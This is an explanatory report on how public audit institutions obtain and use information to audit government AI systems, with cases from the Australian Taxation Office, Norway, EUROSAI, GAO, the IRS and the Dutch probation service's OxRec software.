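# Public auditors' access to information about AI systems

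## What public auditors do and what information they can ask for

Public auditors are official organizations, independent of the government they examine, that audit public bodies and report to a legislature or to the public. A country's highest public audit body is its supreme audit institution (SAI), such as the National Audit Office (NAO) in the United Kingdom or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States. Many states and provinces also have their own auditors. Public auditors traditionally examine public money, but they also examine what ministries and agencies achieve with it and whether those bodies follow the law, so they have begun to audit artificial intelligence. To do this, they need to know how a system was developed and how it behaves in use. Some of this information is in a ministry's files, some is held by the private company that built the system, and some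 was never recorded.

Supreme audit institutions (SAIs) differ in how they are set up and whom they report to. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the SAIs' own development body, distinguishes three models. In the legislative model, the SAI works mainly for parliament, where a committee, often a public accounts committee, considers its reports. In the jurisdictional model, it can hold officials personally liable for losses of public money, as France's Cour des comptes does. In the board model, a group of members makes decisions together and reports to the legislature. The same international principles of independence apply to all three models. They include unrestricted access to information, though national laws vary in how far this right reaches.

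### Three types of audit

*Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the core standard of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), describes auditing as systematically and objectively gathering and weighing evidence to decide whether something meets established criteria. It divides audits into financial, compliance and performance audits. To see how they differ, suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough staff to check 5,000 of them for fraud. It buys a model from a supplier. The model gives every claim a risk score, and staff check the 5,000 claims with the highest scores.

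In a financial audit, auditors check whether the agency's accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud serious enough to influence people who use the accounts. The model matters here only if the accounts depend on it, for example because the agency uses the scores to estimate how much it loses to fraud. In a compliance audit, auditors check whether the agency followed the laws, rules and agreed terms that bind it, which for this model would include data protection and equal-treatment law. In a performance audit, they assess economy, efficiency and effectiveness, such as whether the model finds more fraud for the money than checking 5,000 claims at random.

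Auditors may combine types of audit. Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that audits of AI are usually performance or compliance audits, with some IT auditing added because models tend to be part of larger computer systems. The IT part covers IT general controls, which are the basic controls over access rights, changes, logging and back-ups.

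Some audits of AI do not examine any single system. In March 2026, SAI Israel (2026) announced the final report of a parallel audit in which twelve members of EUROSAI, the SAIs' European organisation, examined how well prepared their governments were to introduce AI. Such an audit can draw largely on strategies, laws and interviews. Access raises harder questions when an auditor wants to assess one system, such as the benefits model.

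### What assurance consists of

Assurance is a conclusion that other people can rely on, reached by an independent auditor and based on evidence and stated criteria. INTOSAI requires at least three parties: the auditor, a responsible party (the benefits agency, in the example) and intended users, such as parliament. The supplier is not one of the three, although it may hold much of the evidence.

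Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges. One for the benefits model might be that the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the model wrongly flags, must not be more than one percentage point higher for women than for men. Criteria can come from laws, standards or good practice, and the users of the audit report must be able to see them. They are often the weakest part of an algorithm audit. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body in which four UK regulators work together, found that most sectors had no settled standards for auditing algorithms, and its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) concluded that an audit without agreed standards yields advice and not assurance. Public auditors have somewhat less difficulty, because the statutes that bind the bodies they audit can serve as criteria. But a law against discrimination rarely specifies what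 gap in error rates counts as discrimination, and somebody has to decide that before the audit can reach a conclusion.

How much information an auditor needs also depends on who does the measuring. In what INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement, the responsible party measures and the auditor checks the result. For example, an agency might publish its model's false positive rates, and the auditor would test whether they are right. All financial audits are attestation engagements. Performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. If an agency has published nothing about its model's errors, the auditor has to start from the underlying documents and data, and needs more of both.

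Auditors can give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example, that the agency's selection of claims complied, in all material respects, with the equal-treatment rules. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing in that work suggested the agency had broken the rules. In some direct reporting engagements, the auditor does not state a level of assurance and instead explains step by step how the findings and criteria led to the conclusion.

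Both levels depend on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and appropriate when it is relevant, valid and reliable. Fifty interviews with staff who like the benefits model are a lot of evidence, but they are not relevant to its false positive rate. A test report from the supplier is relevant to that rate, but the supplier has an interest in the result, so an auditor would want some way of checking the report.

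INTOSAI lists the ways of obtaining audit evidence, and each can be applied to an AI system. Auditors can read the test report (inspection), watch staff work through flagged claims (observation), interview the data scientists (inquiry) and ask the supplier to state in writing which version it delivered (confirmation). They can also work out the error rates again from the test data (recalculation), rerun the model on the same claims (reperformance) or compare the share of flagged claims between regions and years (analytical procedures). The first four methods require little more than cooperation, but auditors need the underlying data to recalculate an error rate and the model itself to rerun it.

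When an audit calls for an opinion, the standard requires auditors to show there if they could not get the evidence they needed. An auditor who lacks evidence on something material but contained issues a qualified opinion, which amounts to "correct, except for this". If the gap is material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. An adverse opinion, by contrast, means that the auditor had the evidence and found serious, widespread faults.

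### Information from design to operation

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) covers the design, development, deployment and monitoring of AI systems. It sets out 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each it gives auditors questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. NAO has since produced a similar catalogue with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The catalogue has separate parts on evaluation before launch and on change control. For the benefits model, the information auditors can ask for is roughly as follows.

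| Stage | Information | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Statement of purpose, with measurable goals | What is the model for, and how will the agency know whether it works? |
| Design | Legal basis and privacy assessment | May the agency use these data about claimants for this purpose? |
| Design | Technical specification and contract | What did the agency order, and what did the supplier promise? |
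| Development | Training data and a record of their origin | Do the past cases resemble the people who claim now? |
| Development | List of variables, with reasons | Does the model use sex or nationality, or something that stands in for them? |
| Development | Code and model parameters | Does the model do what the specification describes? |
| Development | Test plans and results | How often is the model wrong, and about whom? |
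| Deployment | Approvals | Who decided to switch the model on, and what did they know? |
| Deployment | Instructions to staff | Who may overrule a score, and on what grounds? |
| Deployment and operation | Version history | Which version scored a given claim, and what changed afterwards? |
| Operation | Logs of inputs and scores | What happened in one claimant's case? |
| Operation | Staff overrides | Do staff judge cases for themselves? |
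| Operation | Complaints and appeals | Which errors do claimants report? |
| Operation | Monitoring results and corrective actions | Has performance slipped, and what did the agency do about it? |

Mistakes that no later test will catch often start in the design papers. GAO describes a study of an American model for picking out patients who needed extra care. Its developers had used health spending as a stand-in for health need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model missed many of them, even though race was not among its variables. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake. It has records only of the fraud its inspectors found, which depends on where they looked, so a model trained on those cases may learn the inspectors' habits. The auditor can spot this problem from a document that states what the model predicts and why the agency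 chose that target.

In development, the auditor wants to know which data the developers used for training and which for testing. Beckstrom warns that if the two overlap, the test results will probably overstate how well the model later performs on new cases. The specification also matters, because a supplier has little reason to meet a requirement that the agency left out of it. NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* points out that developers often optimise a few numerical measures and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness, and that the people who build a model almost never own it within the decision process.

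Test results need to be detailed enough to use. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent and that the model flags 5,000 claims, including 1,000 of the fraudulent ones. Checking 5,000 claims at random would have caught about 100. The model has also flagged 4,000 of the 98,000 honest claimants, a false positive rate of about 4 per cent. If 10,000 of the honest claimants are single parents and 1,000 of them are flagged, their false positive rate is 10 per cent, against 3.4 per cent for other honest claimants. The overall rate does not show this difference, which is why GAO has auditors ask how a system performs for different groups. In live use, the agency will learn about the 1,000 fraudulent claims that the model missed only if it also checks a random sample of the claims that were not flagged.

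At deployment, the records should show who approved the model and how much say staff keep in decisions. They should also identify the version, because an audit conclusion applies to a system at one point in time. Developers retrain some models every week or even every day, and DRCF notes that earlier test results may no longer apply after retraining. If an agency replaced its model in April and an auditor tests the old one in June, the auditor learns little about how the agency scores claims now.

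A model's accuracy can decline during use even if nobody changes the model. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the statistical properties of the inputs, from model drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. A recession that brought in new kinds of claimants would cause data drift. If fraudsters changed their methods so that the old warning signs no longer indicated fraud, that would be model drift. Auditors look for a limit that the agency set in advance and a record of what it did when the model crossed that limit. Overrides are harder to interpret. If staff almost never overrule a score, either the model is very good or staff aren't really checking its scores, and auditors need to read case files or spend time with caseworkers to tell which.

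All this assumes that the agency kept such records. Keeping them is one part of auditability, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as an AI system's capacity to undergo independent assessment throughout its life.

### Kinds of access and kinds of audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of a system an outsider can see, using terms taken mostly from software testing. Black-box access allows an auditor only to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access allows the auditor to inspect the system's internal workings. For a neural network, these include the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and full access also lets the auditor train the model further to see what emerges. There are many intermediate levels, including one where auditors can run any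 analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it. "Outside-the-box" access provides contextual information, such as documents, data, methods, results of internal tests and details of deployment.

An auditor with black-box access to the benefits model could enter two claims that differ only in the claimant's marital status and compare the scores. White-box access would let the auditor see how much weight the model gives to marital status. The auditor would need contextual information to find out why the agency included marital status and whether one of its lawyers objected. More of one kind of information does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an auditor who has every parameter still cannot tell from them where the training data came from.

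Source code is a borderline case between outside-the-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box, which makes sense for large neural networks because their behaviour depends mostly on their weights. But a simpler model's whole decision rule may be in its code, so white-box access to such a model has to include the code.

DRCF sorts audits of algorithms by what the auditor examines. It designed these categories with regulators in mind, but they also suit public audit well enough.

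- A governance audit checks whether an organisation has the right policies for its system and followed them, using impact assessments, compliance reviews and the like. It can include whether human overseers really scrutinise the system's recommendations.
- An empirical audit measures effects from inputs and outputs. DRCF's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which took an American tool for predicting reoffending and compared its predictions with what people actually did over two years. Such an audit can reveal a problem but generally not its cause.
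- A technical audit looks "under the bonnet" at data, source code and method. It takes time and money, and DRCF considers a deep one relevant to something like medical screening but unnecessary in most contexts.

A governance audit relies on contextual information, while an empirical audit needs only black-box access. A technical audit, as DRCF uses the term, needs the data and at least some white-box access. The term can also be used more loosely for any audit that examines or tests the system itself, including through empirical tests.

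### Four positions on access

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how much a public auditor needs to see. Some think auditors should concentrate on governance, because records and interviews show whether officials kept control of a system and who answers for it. Others think auditors must examine a system's data, code and model for themselves, because records contain only what people believed or chose to write about it. A third group would focus on testing inputs and outputs, since those are what affect citizens and auditors can measure them without learning a supplier's secrets. The most cautious group would let auditors see only what a particular audit question requires, because access can harm privacy, security and commercial confidentiality.

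## The case for auditing governance through records and interviews

A governance audit does not require access to a model. The auditor reads an agency's policies, approvals, risk assessments and monitoring reports, interviews the officials responsible, and judges whether the agency has its AI under control. Audit offices in Australia, Norway and the United States have worked this way, as have the twelve EUROSAI members that ran a parallel audit. The Australian office regards this kind of audit as a first step. A stronger view is that auditors should put most of their effort into records and interviews even when they could do more.

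### Arguments for starting with governance

Auditors already know how to audit governance. They have long asked whether ministries plan, approve and monitor large projects properly, and they can ask the same about an AI model. They also have existing criteria to audit against. For example, if an agency's own policy requires an ethics assessment for every model, the auditor can count the models that have one without first having to decide what gap in error rates is too large.

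Much of what goes wrong with AI in government is also a failure of management. NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is for audit committees, which oversee risk and controls inside public bodies. The guide describes overestimating the readiness of data as a recurring cause of failure, and warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. The benefits agency from the previous section, whose fraud model may have learned its inspectors' habits, could have a management problem of this kind. An auditor who tests the model may find skewed scores, but the agency may have bought such a model because nobody there had the job of questioning the training data. If so, its next model may well have the same fault.

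Governance audits also cover more models than testing does. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) put 14 new models into use in ten and a half months. Auditors who tested models one at a time would soon fall behind, and each result would hold only for the version they tested. A governance audit can find a missing approval procedure, which affects every model an agency builds and needs fixing only once.

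In the 2023–24 financial audits, 56 Australian public bodies told their auditors that they had adopted AI. If an audit office waits until it has hired enough data scientists, parliament goes without independent information in the meantime. Many useful questions need no technical training. For example, the NAO suggests that audit committees ask how managers will decide to stop, scale up or redesign a pilot, and whether anyone can see which pilots are running across the organisation.

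Finally, a governance audit can make later technical work possible. To rerun last year's model, an auditor needs that version of the model and the data that went into it. If the agency kept neither, technical expertise can't recover them, so it makes sense to find out early what agencies keep and to press them to keep more.

### The audit of the Australian Taxation Office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the country's supreme audit institution, spent much of 2024 examining AI at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). Its report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, went to parliament in February 2025. ANAO chose the ATO as the first agency in a new line of audit work because the ATO relies heavily on technology.

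In the foreword, Auditor-General Caralee McLiesh explains that ANAO began with governance because it could already offer parliament assurance about how agencies govern new technology. It would continue these audits while it developed the capability for more technical ones, which would require investment in knowledge, methods and skills. Once it has that capability, the office aims to test more deeply how AI tools operate in practice.

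ANAO's three audit criteria were whether the ATO had effective governance arrangements for adopting AI, whether it had effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models, and whether it was effectively monitoring, evaluating and reporting on its adoption of AI. As of May 2024, the ATO had 43 models in production, all of which it had built itself. This made the audit easier than many would be, because the developers were ATO officials and the auditors didn't have to go through a supplier to get the developers' files. The ATO had also approved eight publicly available generative AI tools that it considered low-risk.

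On the first criterion, ANAO found that the ATO lacked a sufficient central view of where it was using AI. The ATO had adopted an automation and AI strategy in October 2022 but had no suitable arrangements for carrying it out. Responsibilities for AI were not always clear, across the organisation or for individual models. The ATO had recognised that its risk assessments did not adequately address risks specific to AI.

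The ATO had a data ethics framework that required models to have an ethics assessment. The audit found that 74 per cent of the models in production in August 2024 had no completed assessment, or about 32 of the 43 if the number of models had not changed since May. To establish this, the auditors needed a list of models, the framework and the completed assessments, but they did not need to understand how any of the models worked.

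For the second criterion, ANAO looked at the 14 models that the ATO had developed and deployed between July 2023 and mid-May 2024. Recent models are a sensible choice because they show how an agency works now, and the people who built them are more likely to be available to answer questions. The ATO had no framework of policies and procedures for designing or developing models, so practice varied.

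| Stage | What ANAO found for the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Design | The ATO had largely defined the business problem and people's roles. There were gaps in planning and risk management, in ethical, privacy, security and legal assessment, and in record keeping. |
| Development | Approaches differed on whether data were suitable, how to test and validate a model, and how to make decisions. |
| Deployment | The ATO had planned deployment, but had only partially verified and validated the models. |
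| Operation | There was no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring and reporting. |

The last row concerns the third criterion. ANAO found no evidence of structured and regular monitoring of the ATO's own models in production. It did find some examples of monitoring in a group of models for work-related expenses, which it examined more closely, but the ATO's reporting on these models included no baselines, so it could not show what difference they had made. For example, if tax officers find errors in 30 per cent of the expense claims a model picks out, the model is an improvement only if they used to find errors in a smaller share of the claims they checked.

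ANAO rated the ATO "partly effective" on all three criteria and overall. This middle grade covers a wide range, since ANAO also concluded that the ATO lacked effective arrangements for designing, developing, deploying and monitoring its models. A member of parliament who read only the grade would get a milder impression than one who read the findings.

The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations:

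1. Bring the way it carries out its AI strategy into line with its organisation-wide requirements.
2. Define who is accountable for AI, down to individual models and systems.
3. Review the risk that staff misuse data and analytics, and update the controls to take account of AI.
4. Complete the missing ethics assessments, monitor compliance with the ethics framework and specify what makes a model reproducible and auditable.
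5. Introduce policies and procedures for designing, developing, deploying and assuring models.
6. Measure whether the AI strategy is working.
7. Manage information in a way that supports transparency and accountability.

None of these requires the ATO to change or withdraw a particular model, because ANAO had not tested one. But the fourth helps whoever tests the models later, because reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the steps and get the same result. Few agencies will build it in unless asked.

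Before the report was published, the ATO set up a data and analytics governance committee in September 2024, and in November it made its chief data officer the accountable official under the government's AI policy. It planned to have its own AI policy and risk guidance by December 2025, and organisation-wide monitoring of model performance by December 2026, 22 months after the report. An agency can therefore agree quickly to all of a governance audit's recommendations and still leave models unmonitored for a long time. Parliament needs a follow-up audit to find out whether the ATO has kept to these dates and whether the new monitoring would catch a failing model.

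### Surveys in Norway and across Europe

The Australian auditors examined one agency fairly deeply, while the National Audit Office of Norway had already tried to cover a whole central government in *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). It sent one survey to around 200 agencies to find out which ones used AI, and a second to 66 agencies, where more than 100 respondents described close to 200 systems. It also studied four projects, at the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, the public service pension fund and a hospital in Trondheim. It picked these partly for the complexity of the models and their use of personal data.

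The Norwegian auditors examined whether agencies were using AI to improve services, whether they followed the government's ethical principles, and whether the digitalisation ministry's coordination encouraged responsible use. Fewer than half of the agencies had any experience with AI, and 56 per cent of those that did had worked on only one to three projects. The auditors found that agencies followed the ethical principles to varying degrees. They rated the ministry's efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three levels of criticism, in part because it had done too little to help agencies use AI. They could not have reached that conclusion by testing models, because agencies without AI have no models to test.

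The results of such surveys depend on how AI is defined and on honest, well-informed answers. The National Audit Office of Norway used the government's own broad definition of AI, which includes software robots that follow fixed rules. More than half of the surveyed systems used only simple models, and the auditors acknowledge that a stricter definition would have given a much lower count. A respondent also cannot report a bias that the agency never looked for. The four case studies help with this but cover only a small fraction of the systems.

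The parallel audit by twelve EUROSAI members, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025, was broader still. The participating SAIs chose nine topics by vote, including strategy, budgets, security, staff and government projects. According to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), they then drew up more than 92 questions. Answers could be yes or no, a number or a longer response, and the coordinators sorted the longer responses under common terms so that they could compare countries.

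Auditing through records and interviews works well for showing where governments have made promises without the means to keep them. All the countries reported a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half reported a clearly defined AI budget. All had some policy on sharing data, but legal and technical barriers still hindered sharing. The auditors also found that governments were introducing AI faster than they could show what it achieved, and that performance measures focused on efficiency at the expense of service quality, model performance and risk.

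EUROSAI acknowledges most of the comparison's weaknesses. Not all participants could get answers to every question, so a low count may partly reflect missing answers. The audit offices have different mandates, and because Switzerland is a federal state, a strategy there may apply only to the federal administration. A bigger problem is that a yes-or-no question about an oversight body shows only whether the body exists, not how many staff it has, how often it meets or whether it can stop projects.

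Reported benefits call for similar caution. Many of the countries told the auditors that AI had improved productivity. But in its May 2026 guide, NAO is sceptical of claims that such gains produce substantial savings for an organisation. A few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time, and work finished faster at one step may wait longer for approval at the next. Officials can sincerely report that AI saves them time even if their agency handles no more cases than before, so an auditor would have to measure output to find out whether it handles more.

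### Practice in the United States

GAO published its framework for this work in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. The framework also covers data and performance, so an auditor who used all of it would go well beyond governance. GAO's recent work on defence gives an idea of how far American audits go in practice.

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Department of Defense was carrying out its policy on "Responsible AI", which is meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy and so speed up its adoption. Officials reported 378 AI uses in the department as of February 2026. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition. GAO relied mostly on guidance documents and on what officials told its auditors. It traced responsibilities from a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work, through later reorganisations, to a January 2026 strategy that prioritised speed. A chief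 digital and AI officer sets policy, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the chief officer define roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency for the forum where the department discusses such issues. It also recommended that the officer act on the department's need for people with the right skills, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to implement GAO's earlier recommendations on similar problems.

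Those aims are reasonable, because in a department with hundreds of AI uses and a strategy that favours speed, it matters who can raise concerns and where. But a recommendation about meetings does not show how often automatic target recognition mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. GAO's appeal to Congress also shows that GAO, like ANAO, depends on others to act on its findings.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had several audits in one year. In March 2026, GAO reported that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory as of June 2025. The IRS did not have to list 65 of these publicly, because they were too sensitive or still in research and development. Ordinary audit access therefore let GAO see more than twice as many uses as the public list could show. GAO also found that the internal inventory left out some tools and that more than a quarter of its entries stated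 no expected benefit.

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS from within the Treasury, examined how the IRS checked the data for its high-impact models, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had checked the data's quality, but the auditors found records of numerous testing procedures for only one of five use cases and no testing documentation for the other four. Managers agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions, but they had not made them a priority.

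The five cases show why an auditor should combine interviews with records. An auditor who only held interviews might have reported that the IRS checks its data, while one who only read files might have reported that it mostly doesn't. Having done both, the inspector general could report that staff described checks which they could not document in four cases. Written policy would also have been a poor guide, because the IRS rules on AI governance call for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and for processes to measure how well they perform. Five cases are too few to estimate how common undocumented checks are across the IRS. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) counts hundreds of AI uses there, some without a risk assessment.

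The IRS accepted the recommendation to standardise and document its checks, and Bracken reports that managers said they had already done so. The IRS also promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use.

### What a governance audit can conclude

The audits described so far support firm conclusions about how agencies govern their AI. ANAO could conclude that the ATO had broken its own rule on ethics assessments, and the inspector general could conclude that IRS staff had not documented their checks. Auditors can also establish that an agency cannot tell whether its AI works. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on an audit in which the same inspector general found that the IRS's performance data for its chatbots were unreliable. The auditors could not establish from those data whether the chatbots helped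 taxpayers, but they could conclude that the IRS had a limited ability to tell, which is a serious finding about a service the public already uses.

ANAO found that 74 per cent of the ATO's models lacked an ethics assessment, and concluded that the gaps impaired the ATO's ability to demonstrate that its models were fair, reliable and safe. Such findings do not show that any of the models were unfair, because a careful team can build a good model without completing the assessment.

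The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because people who hear that an agency has passed an audit tend to stop worrying. Suppose the benefits agency does everything a governance auditor could ask. It has a policy, a named owner for its fraud model, monthly monitoring and a signed ethics assessment. The assessment includes a fairness test, in which staff calculated the share of flagged claims that turned out to be fraudulent. The share was 20 per cent both for single parents (250 of 1,250) and for all other claimants (750 of 3,750). The agency decides that a flag is equally reliable for both groups and approves the model.

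Yet this is the same model as in the previous section, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent for single parents and 3.4 per cent for everyone else. An honest single parent is about three times as likely to face an investigation as another honest claimant. The agency followed its procedure, and every number in the file is correct. It also had an understandable reason for its choice of test. Staff check all the flagged claims, so the agency knows how many of them were fraudulent, but to calculate a false positive rate it would also need to estimate how many of the claimants nobody checked were honest.

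A governance auditor who knows about false positive rates could ask for them, but somebody has to calculate them. If the agency does it, the auditor must decide whether to trust its figures. Records show what the agency measured and can show that it left something out, but the auditor cannot get the missing measurement from them.

Counting documents may also encourage agencies to produce them just for the audit. The ATO could bring its 74 per cent down to zero by having staff fill in a few dozen forms, and a later audit that only counted forms would record a great improvement. To guard against this, the auditor can read a sample of the assessments, ask the people who wrote them what they looked at, and check whether any assessment ever led the agency to change, delay or drop a model. If dozens of assessments had no such effect, either the models were all fine already or the assessments were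 a formality.

Supporters of governance audits reasonably reply that auditors do not need to do every measurement themselves if they can get agencies to measure the right things. In 2025, for example, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that the IRS could use the results of completed tax examinations in the AI models that select cases. An agency that checks a model's predictions against such results all year will learn more than an auditor who visits once. This approach works best where the agency wants to know how well its model performs. Parliament has more reason to want an independent measurement where the agency has already defended the model in public, or where the errors affect people who rarely complain.

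INTOSAI requires audit evidence to be relevant to the conclusion, so the kind of evidence auditors have determines what they can give assurance about. Policies, minutes and interviews are relevant evidence of how an agency manages AI, so an auditor can give assurance about that, but they are only indirect evidence of error rates. The title of ANAO's report is consistent with this limit because it describes only an audit of governance. A minister who told parliament that the auditors had examined the AI and found it sound would be overstating what such an audit can show.

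A governance audit is still a good way to decide which models to test. An auditor with time for technical audits of two of the ATO's 43 models could start with those that affect many taxpayers, have no ethics assessment and have not been monitored since launch. The Netherlands Court of Audit has already gone further and examined individual algorithms, which requires the data, the code and people who can read them.

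## The case for examining data, code and models directly

Officials and developers document what they intend to build and what they believe they have built, but the software that scores people may differ from both. If a programmer made a mistake that nobody has found, an auditor can read an accurate specification, interview honest staff and still wrongly conclude that the system works as designed. To find the mistake, someone has to read the code, or run it and compare the results with the specification.

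Direct access can also make auditors less dependent on the agency they audit. The benefits agency's own fairness test did not detect the higher false positive rate for single parents, but an auditor with the underlying data can choose another measure and calculate it without the agency's help.

Supporters of technical audits want auditors to check the claims in an agency's documents against the system itself. They don't usually want to abolish governance audits.

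### Errors in the Dutch probation service's software

A Dutch investigation supports this view. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), published by the government in February 2026, the Dutch inspectorate for justice and security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined how the country's three probation organisations predict reoffending. The inspectorate is a government supervisor, not a public auditor, but an auditor with the same access could do the same work.

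Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec, the most widely used of the formulas. A probation officer enters 13 facts about a suspect or offender, such as age, sex, income and drug use. Each answer raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount, called a model parameter, and a formula turns the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low and one above 50 per cent as high. The officer considers the result when advising prosecutors and courts. In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year.

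The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They read policies, scientific studies and training materials, and interviewed managers, IT staff and five probation officers. They also examined the source code, the functional design (a description of what the software should do) and the version history. Since the Oxford researchers had published their formula, the inspectors could compare it with the code. They found three defects:

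- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. Estimates were therefore too low for prisoners and too high for the others.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison at all.
- For general reoffending, the parameter for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the estimated risk too low for people who had them.

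All three errors had been there since the service began using OxRec in 2018. The second did no harm as long as the first, the swap, remained, because the swap sent people with short prison terms back to the correct formula. Correcting only the swap would have made these people's scores wrong.

The service had also left out two of the original variables in a way that distorted individual scores. To avoid discrimination, it did not ask about migration background. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the points for having one, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used. It also scored everyone as having no severe mental illness, so its estimates were too low for people with conditions such as psychosis.

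To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one both as the developers intended and as the service's software did. For general reoffending, the software put about 21 per cent of the combinations in the wrong risk category (14.4 per cent too low and 6.7 per cent too high). For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent were in the wrong category.

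Each combination counts once in these percentages, whether it describes thousands of offenders or none, so the share of people whom the service put in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21 per cent. The inspectors would have had to recalculate the scores in real cases to find out. They also did not examine how much the errors changed the service's advice or what courts did with it.

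Several of the other findings did not depend on the code, as the following table shows.

| Finding | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas and a wrong parameter since 2018 | Source code, functional design and version history, compared with the published formula |
| Wrong risk category for about 21 per cent of combinations | Calculations with both versions of the formula |
| Parameters based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009 | Published studies |
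| No privacy assessment covering the formulas | The service's files and answers |
| Two variables, income and a neighbourhood score, that probably act as stand-ins for ethnicity or nationality | The list of variables and guidance from the Dutch human rights institute |
| A risk that officers rely on OxRec too much | Training materials, interviews, figures on use and the order of steps in the software |

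An auditor who read only the documents would have had good reasons to worry, but would not have learned that the software had been giving wrong scores for seven years. The published studies show that OxRec was worse at distinguishing people who reoffend from people who don't in the Netherlands than in Sweden. It scored 0.68 on Dutch data and 0.75 on Swedish data, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The auditor could also have discovered that the service had too few software tests to catch programming errors.

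The documents also gave some false reassurance. The service could truthfully say that the developers had tested OxRec on data about 15,401 Dutch people before it came into use, but they had tested the published formula, which differed from what the service's software calculated.

An auditor could have noticed the problem without seeing the code, by entering data for a few fictional offenders and comparing the results with scores calculated by hand from the published formula. With the code and version history, the inspectors could also identify what caused the errors and when they began. Few agencies use a model with a published formula, so most auditors would need more internal information.

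Direct examination can also clear a system. The inspectors found no programming errors in three other formulas, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. But they noted that the software did not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one formula.

The inspectors warned the service's directors in July 2025, and the service began to correct the software. According to a letter to parliament from the Dutch justice ministry, the service suspended its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026 and planned to resume once it had made all the improvements.

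### What auditors request and test

The inspectors could compare the code with a published formula, but auditors of a machine-learning model rarely have such a benchmark and need other tests. *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper by the supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, describes these tests. Published in November 2020 and updated in 2023, it includes a catalogue of risks and tests and a spreadsheet that guides auditors through them. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, wrote in its announcement, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, that the five institutions had drawn on scientific research, pilot audits of AI and audits of ordinary software projects. The white paper is for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning.

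The Norwegian auditors used the white paper to assess the four AI projects in their 2024 audit of central government. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, the list of questions from the Office of the Auditor General of Norway, gives a good idea of what to request. The main areas are below, with the tests the material permits and the skills an auditor would need for them.

| Area | What the auditor requests | Test it permits | Skill needed |
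|---|---|---|---|
| Project management and governance | Goals, roles, risk analyses and agreements with outside developers | Compare results with goals, and check that someone can maintain the model after consultants leave | Ordinary performance auditing |
| Data | Training, validation and test data, with sources and selection rules | Look for overlaps, missing groups and personal data that the model doesn't need | Data analysis and privacy law |
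| Model development | Code, parameters, settings and records of the software and hardware | Rerun or retrain the model and compare it with alternatives | Programming and machine learning |
| Equal treatment | Scores, true outcomes and group membership for individual cases | Calculate error rates by group, or change one characteristic and rerun | Statistics and discrimination law |
| Operation | Logs, monitoring results and plans for retraining | Compare current performance with performance at launch | Data analysis |
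| IT general controls | User accounts, privileges, change records and back-ups | Match accounts to current staff and trace changes to their approval | IT auditing |

The first row requires no knowledge of AI, and Beckstrom points out that good documentation and knowledgeable agency staff reduce the need for specialist skills elsewhere. But an auditor who relies on the agency's specialists to explain a model is less independent of them. The tests that follow reduce that reliance.

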